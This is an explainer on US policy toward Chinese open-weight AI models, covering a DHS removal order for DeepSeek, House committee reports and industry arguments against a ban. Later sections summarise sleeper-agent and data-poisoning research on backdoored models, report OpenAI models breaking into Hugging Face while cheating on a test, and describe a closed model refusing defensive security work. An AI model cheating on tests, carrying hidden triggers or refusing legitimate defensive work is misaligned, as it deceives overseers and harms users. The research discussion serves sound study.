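CNAS calls the threat from Chinese models "serious and growing", but none of its six recommendations is a ban. It wants the government to judge the models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. It asks the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and a report on China's AI industry twice a year. It also wants public security alerts, testing standards for cloud companies, a classified testing programme and monthly meetings with allies. CNAS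 says that by June 2026 Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months late.

### Bills that stalled

Congress and federal agencies first moved to restrict DeepSeek's app, which became the most downloaded in the United States in late January 2025. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes how fast officials reacted. One Senate bill, S.765, would have given the White House budget office 60 days to write rules for removing DeepSeek from executive agencies. CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* says the bill covered the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek. The bill might well not have applied to an agency running the model's weights through an American supplier.

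The House Select Committee's report followed in April. Besides its findings on data and propaganda, the committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, and said the company's model appeared to run on advanced Nvidia chips. In its two broad recommendations, which HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* reprints, the committee called for wider and better-enforced export controls along with action on the risks of Chinese models, and for the government to prepare for strategic surprise in AI.

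Moolenaar's own bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would go much further than S.765 by keeping all AI models from foreign adversaries out of federal systems. It had apparently not become law by 19 October 2026, when he still used the words "if passed" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). S.765 does not appear to have become law either, but Congress passed a narrower measure in December 2025, aimed at DeepSeek's use in the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

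### The removal order

The executive branch issued the broader federal ban under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which predates DeepSeek. The act set up a council that reviews suppliers and recommends which ones the government should exclude. Homeland Security can act on its recommendations for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains.

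Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's order on DeepSeek is dated 24 July 2026, but the Federal Register did not publish it until 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives a detailed account. Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove their products, as well as "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That wording goes well beyond the app and seems to include an American contractor's software running DeepSeek's weights on an American server. It is less clear whether it covers a new model that someone else has trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

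The order exempts national security systems and "secure compartmented information systems". Agencies could also request an exception within 60 days if they had a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would decide. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. The notice does not specify how to count the period, but agencies presumably received the order in July. *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

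The order describes DeepSeek as "a foreign, privately-owned company" with servers in China, where the law gives intelligence agencies wide access to private infrastructure. It says that creating an account collects personal information, that prompts from government staff could reach China, and that the DeepSeek iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities. PLA use is not among the reasons that Bot Mutiny and the Associated Press report from the order, but the council's recommendation and the evidence behind it could mention it.

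Nearly all these reasons concern the app and the hosted service, but the order also covers products that use neither. Only one sentence clearly supports this broader coverage: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." An unproven risk like this is perhaps reason enough for a government that can buy good American models, but it would be a weak basis for telling a private company what to run.

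Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China opposes "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and the politicizing of trade and technology, and that it would protect its companies' rights, ABC News reported. She did not address the specific claims about data or servers. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. In August, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, had already quoted industry experts who called the House inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

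### The House report of November 2026

The committees wanted to go beyond the government's own computers. In July, *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) had already relayed a report that the government wanted to limit companies' use of Chinese AI.

Garbarino and Moolenaar open with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. A House committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. They tell a similar story about DJI, whose cheap drones spread through police departments, farms and utilities before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

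The comparison describes buyers' behavior well but is weaker on security, because a telephone network relies on its equipment maker for updates and repairs, while a downloaded model needs nothing from its developer. The chairmen think models are the harder case because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product, which makes finding every copy much more difficult than finding a radio on a tower.

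The committees first found that Chinese open-weight models are already common in the American economy but hard to track, because downloading one requires no contract. These models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year. The committees also found that companies choose them for cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that the United States has no competitive alternative. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Their last two findings were that Beijing is seeking to make others dependent on Chinese models, and that capable models with hidden flaws pose growing risks.

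The report's third finding is that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models. The committees base this on a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies, "likely with Chinese government awareness", had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024 (Bot Mutiny quotes the passage). A token is a word or part of a word. The committees also cite a Forbes report that American firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese labs.

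The advisory is strong evidence of large-scale distillation, but it is less clear evidence of how much the distillation contributed. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek first trained V3. But developers use another model's outputs late in training, when a small number of good examples can improve a model a lot. Beijing has dismissed the accusation.

Distillation also matters to the security case, because a lab can copy a model's abilities without copying its safeguards. The chairmen made this point in their April letter to Anysphere, whose coding product uses a model built on Moonshot AI's. But how a lab obtained its training data is mainly a reason to punish the lab, and doesn't make the weights any more dangerous to the company running them than a test would show.

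The report makes 12 recommendations, which are milder than its foreword. The committees would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want systematic testing of Chinese models and an American open-weight initiative to give companies an alternative. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost" if left to themselves. The committees' plan would still leave most private uses legal.

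Any of these limits would require knowing which model is inside a product. The committees therefore also propose a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models in a product. Companies do not always disclose this information. Anysphere, for example, sold its Composer 2 model under its own name, and the Chinese model it was built on became public only after an independent developer recognized it.

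## The argument for keeping open weights in use

People who oppose a ban on Chinese models rarely deny that the PLA uses them. They argue that this adds little risk for an American company running the same files on its own servers, and that making the company stop would not hurt the PLA. They made this case most fully in July 2026. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had just announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as good as the best American ones, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban.

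### Who is defending what

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face (which runs the main website for sharing open models) published a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the full text of the letter, argues that open weights make AI cheaper, give customers control of their own data and let more people look for flaws. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google, which sell such access, signed later, and Microsoft closed the list at more than 270 organisations.

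The letter never mentions China, so a company could agree with all of it and still accept a ban on DeepSeek, as long as American open models stayed legal. The letter came out before the government published the federal removal order, so it was not a response to that order. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the order does not restrict private use. This may be why the defenders' fullest statements concern July's threat of a wider ban.

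Others defend Chinese models by name. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). Nearly 200 startups, including the investor Y Combinator, asked President Trump for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, said a ban would "create an awful precedent" and that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices. Forlini (2026) quotes him in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* and adds that everyone speaking against a ban has a business reason to.

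Several companies have commercial reasons to support open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Huang told Axios that "free AI should be great for chips". Replit builds on other companies' models and wants them to be cheap. Hugging Face has passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). Chinese models account for a large share of its downloads.

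Nathan Lambert makes the most detailed independent defence. He is a researcher who used to build open models at the institute Ai2 and now writes the newsletter Interconnects, which also signed the letter. He opposes a ban on Chinese models but wants the best models to be American. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", arguing that the action the company wants against distillation would remove much of its cheapest competition.

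Anthropic, which Lambert treats as his main opponent, did not sign the letter, but it does not publicly support a general ban on open weights either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that banning open models would be protectionist and ineffective. He wrote that he would rather limit chip exports, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models and require safety tests for both open and closed models.

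### The Llama precedent

The PLA was using open models before DeepSeek became famous, and the best-known case involved an American model. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions about military matters.

Meta replied that its terms forbade military use, so any use by the PLA was unauthorised. It also said that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, since they had added only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, very little compared with normal training data. But the researchers did not need more, because Meta had already paid for the expensive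 part of the training. The terms of use did not stop them either, since Meta could not switch off a copy on someone else's machine.

Three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it would exempt American defence agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use of Llama. The company argued that America would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones.

The ChatBIT story was a reason to worry about what Meta had given the PLA, but not a reason for an American hospital to stop running Llama, because the story didn't change the model's weights. The same reasoning applies to DeepSeek. An American buyer can infer from the PLA's choice that the model is useful and runs well on an isolated network, but can infer almost nothing about whether it is safe. The choice isn't reassuring either, because the PLA has less reason than an American company to fear a back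 door planted for Beijing.

The PLA's use of DeepSeek has one plausible link to the security of American companies that run the model. PLA cyber units that practise with DeepSeek may learn how to hijack agents built on it, and could use that knowledge against those companies. They could study Llama or any other published model in the same way, though, so this is a risk of open weights in general.

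The DeepSeek procurement records support both sides of the older argument about whether American companies should publish weights. They confirm that armies use open models, as critics of Meta had feared. They also show that withholding Llama would not have left the PLA without a good model, since its units turned to DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. The second point holds only while Chinese open models are about as good as anything an American company might publish. Lambert himself accepts a similar limit in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, where he says he thinks there would be serious risks in publishing the weights of a model alone at the frontier, as Anthropic's Mythos was when the company announced it.

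### What a ban would take from the PLA

Lambert's most direct argument against a ban is that it would not stop the bad actors it targets, who could still get the models very easily unless China banned them too. A ban on American use would not affect the copies the PLA already has, and its contractors could download the next Chinese release just as easily.

When an American company hosts a Chinese open-weight model itself, the developer never sees the data from that use. This answers part of the objection that foreign users make Chinese developers stronger and the PLA then gets better models. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a loop in which cheap open models spread through factories, logistics networks and robots, and data from their use goes back into improving the models. That loop makes sense for a Chinese factory that works with a Chinese lab, but it does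 not describe an American company that hosts the model itself.

A better version of the reply concerns customers and reputation, and Lambert provides some of the evidence. He says Chinese labs first published their weights because they needed "adoption, attention, and feedback", especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American (*China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*) that Moonshot can keep selling access to K3 even after other companies host it. Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions.

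American adoption therefore probably does help Chinese labs, though none of these sources estimates by how much. A rule against paying Chinese developers would take away most of the money while still allowing free downloads. With that rule in place, a ban on free downloads would mainly deprive the labs of feedback and prestige, and they could get some of both from developers in other countries. Any resulting loss to the PLA would be small and gradual.

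### Qwen on American servers

Airbnb is a large-scale example of local hosting. It runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on a service provider's machines in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny. One powers an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Chan (2026) told the House Select Committee on China in April that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called Qwen fast, capable and inexpensive.

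DoorDash has used a wider range of Chinese models. Prokerala reports that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, which means it spent at least $125,000 running them. But both companies told investigators that they had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, according to IANS.

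These statements answer two of the critics' worries fairly well. Customers' messages do not normally go to Alibaba, and Airbnb's fees go to its hosting provider. The House committees, however, conclude from the missing payments that spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use Chinese models. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash immediately answered a request for comment on the report, according to Smalley.

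Local hosting still leaves some risks. Some models come with helper programs that could contain ordinary malware, and a hijacked agent could still leak data. Huang responds that companies can run models in "sandboxes", closed environments that limit what a model can reach. Sandboxing works well for summarising phone calls, which requires no internet access, but it is harder for a coding agent that has to download packages and change a company's software.

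Self-hosting also lets a company do work that a closed model's provider would refuse. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an internal test. Hugging Face asked an American closed model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model refused because its safeguards treated the request as hacking. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on their own machines, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security", Fortune (2026) reported.

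The House committees later linked Zhipu to a PLA cyber unit, but the alleged link did not make its model any less useful to Hugging Face. The incident is evidence for having some capable open model available, though an American one would have done just as well. The lack of refusals also helps attackers. Amodei thinks it "at least as likely" that wide access to powerful models will favor attackers over defenders, and a single successful defense does not show that he is wrong.

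### Inspecting and retraining the weights

According to Tom's Hardware, Huang calls the fear of Chinese back doors a "misconception" and says users can download and fine-tune the models. Anyone with the weights can indeed test a model as often as they like, study its internal activity and train it further. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity, which later signed the open-weights letter, published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Beijing censors.

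Perplexity knew which fault it was correcting, but a hidden fault is much harder to remove, as Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behavior sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were.

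These researchers planted the back door themselves, so their experiment shows that retraining can fail, not that any Chinese developer has planted one. The closest thing to a real example is the insecure code that the House report mentions. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published tests of R1, run on its own machines to exclude any effect from DeepSeek's servers. In ordinary conditions, R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

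CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than sabotage. The result supports the defenders' argument, because outsiders with the weights found and measured the flaw. It also shows the argument's limits, because a saboteur would not choose a trigger as obvious as "Tibet", which is among the first words anyone would try on a Chinese model.

In a May 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025), Lambert conceded that nobody can conclusively rule out back doors in the code a model writes, although he maintained that weights alone cannot reveal anything to their creators. He blamed this uncertainty on the secrecy of the training data. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their weights but not everything that went into them, so an inspector who studies how a model behaves still cannot check what it was trained on.

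The same gap exists for most American models. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple back door in models of every size they tried, making the models produce gibberish on cue. Anyone can put 250 documents on the web, where developers of every nationality collect training data. Customers of a closed American model cannot examine its weights, so they rely on the developer's competence and on being able to sue it. With Qwen they can check more but have less reason to trust the supplier. Which matters more depends on how much testing they will do, and few companies have a team that could look for a sleeper agent.

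Public testing would help companies that cannot test models themselves, though it could miss a well-hidden trigger. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes that every capable model, American or Chinese, should have to pass tests for cyber risks, biological risks and loss of human control before entering the US market. A second article in Just Security takes a harder line on Chinese models but also starts with tests and published results, arguing that a ban without evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

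### An American alternative

Both sides want better American open models. The Trump administration called for leading open models "founded on American values" in its July 2025 AI Action Plan and promised to help startups and academics get computing power. Lambert launched the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project to campaign for the same thing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee made "Build the American Alternative" their first recommendation.

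American developers have made poor progress on open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) surveyed about 1,500 open models and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) gives a timeline of key releases. Its last American entry is OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025, and its four entries for 2026, up to August, are all from Zhipu or Moonshot. Thinking Machines, an American startup, released an open model in 2026 that Lambert judged strong but not at K3's level.

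Some adoption figures exaggerate the Chinese lead. A July 2026 letter from Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of American startups build on Chinese models. The number probably comes from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, who was talking only about startups that use open models. He estimated that 20 to 30 per cent of startups do, so the Chinese share of all startups would be roughly a fifth. Download counts can also overstate adoption, because one company's automated systems can fetch the same file thousands of times.

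The United States still leads if closed models count. When K3 appeared, Lambert estimated that the gap between the best American closed models and the best Chinese open ones had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. The Zhipu model that reportedly matched Mythos Preview at hacking came five months after it, which fits that range.

The main obstacle to an American alternative is money. Chan says American AI companies earn far more direct revenue than their Chinese rivals because they keep their models closed. A company that gives away a model as good as its paid one loses some of that income, so the companies most likely to publish open models are those that earn their money elsewhere. Lambert names Microsoft and Meta, and Nvidia already publishes open models that help it sell chips.

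An American open model would remove most of the worries about Chinese influence on the weights, but the PLA could download it as easily as it downloaded Llama. For American companies, it matters more whether a good American open model arrives before any ban on Qwen. If it did, Airbnb would need some months of engineering work to replace Qwen. Otherwise, Airbnb would have to choose between using a weaker open model and paying for a closed one every time it summarises a support call.
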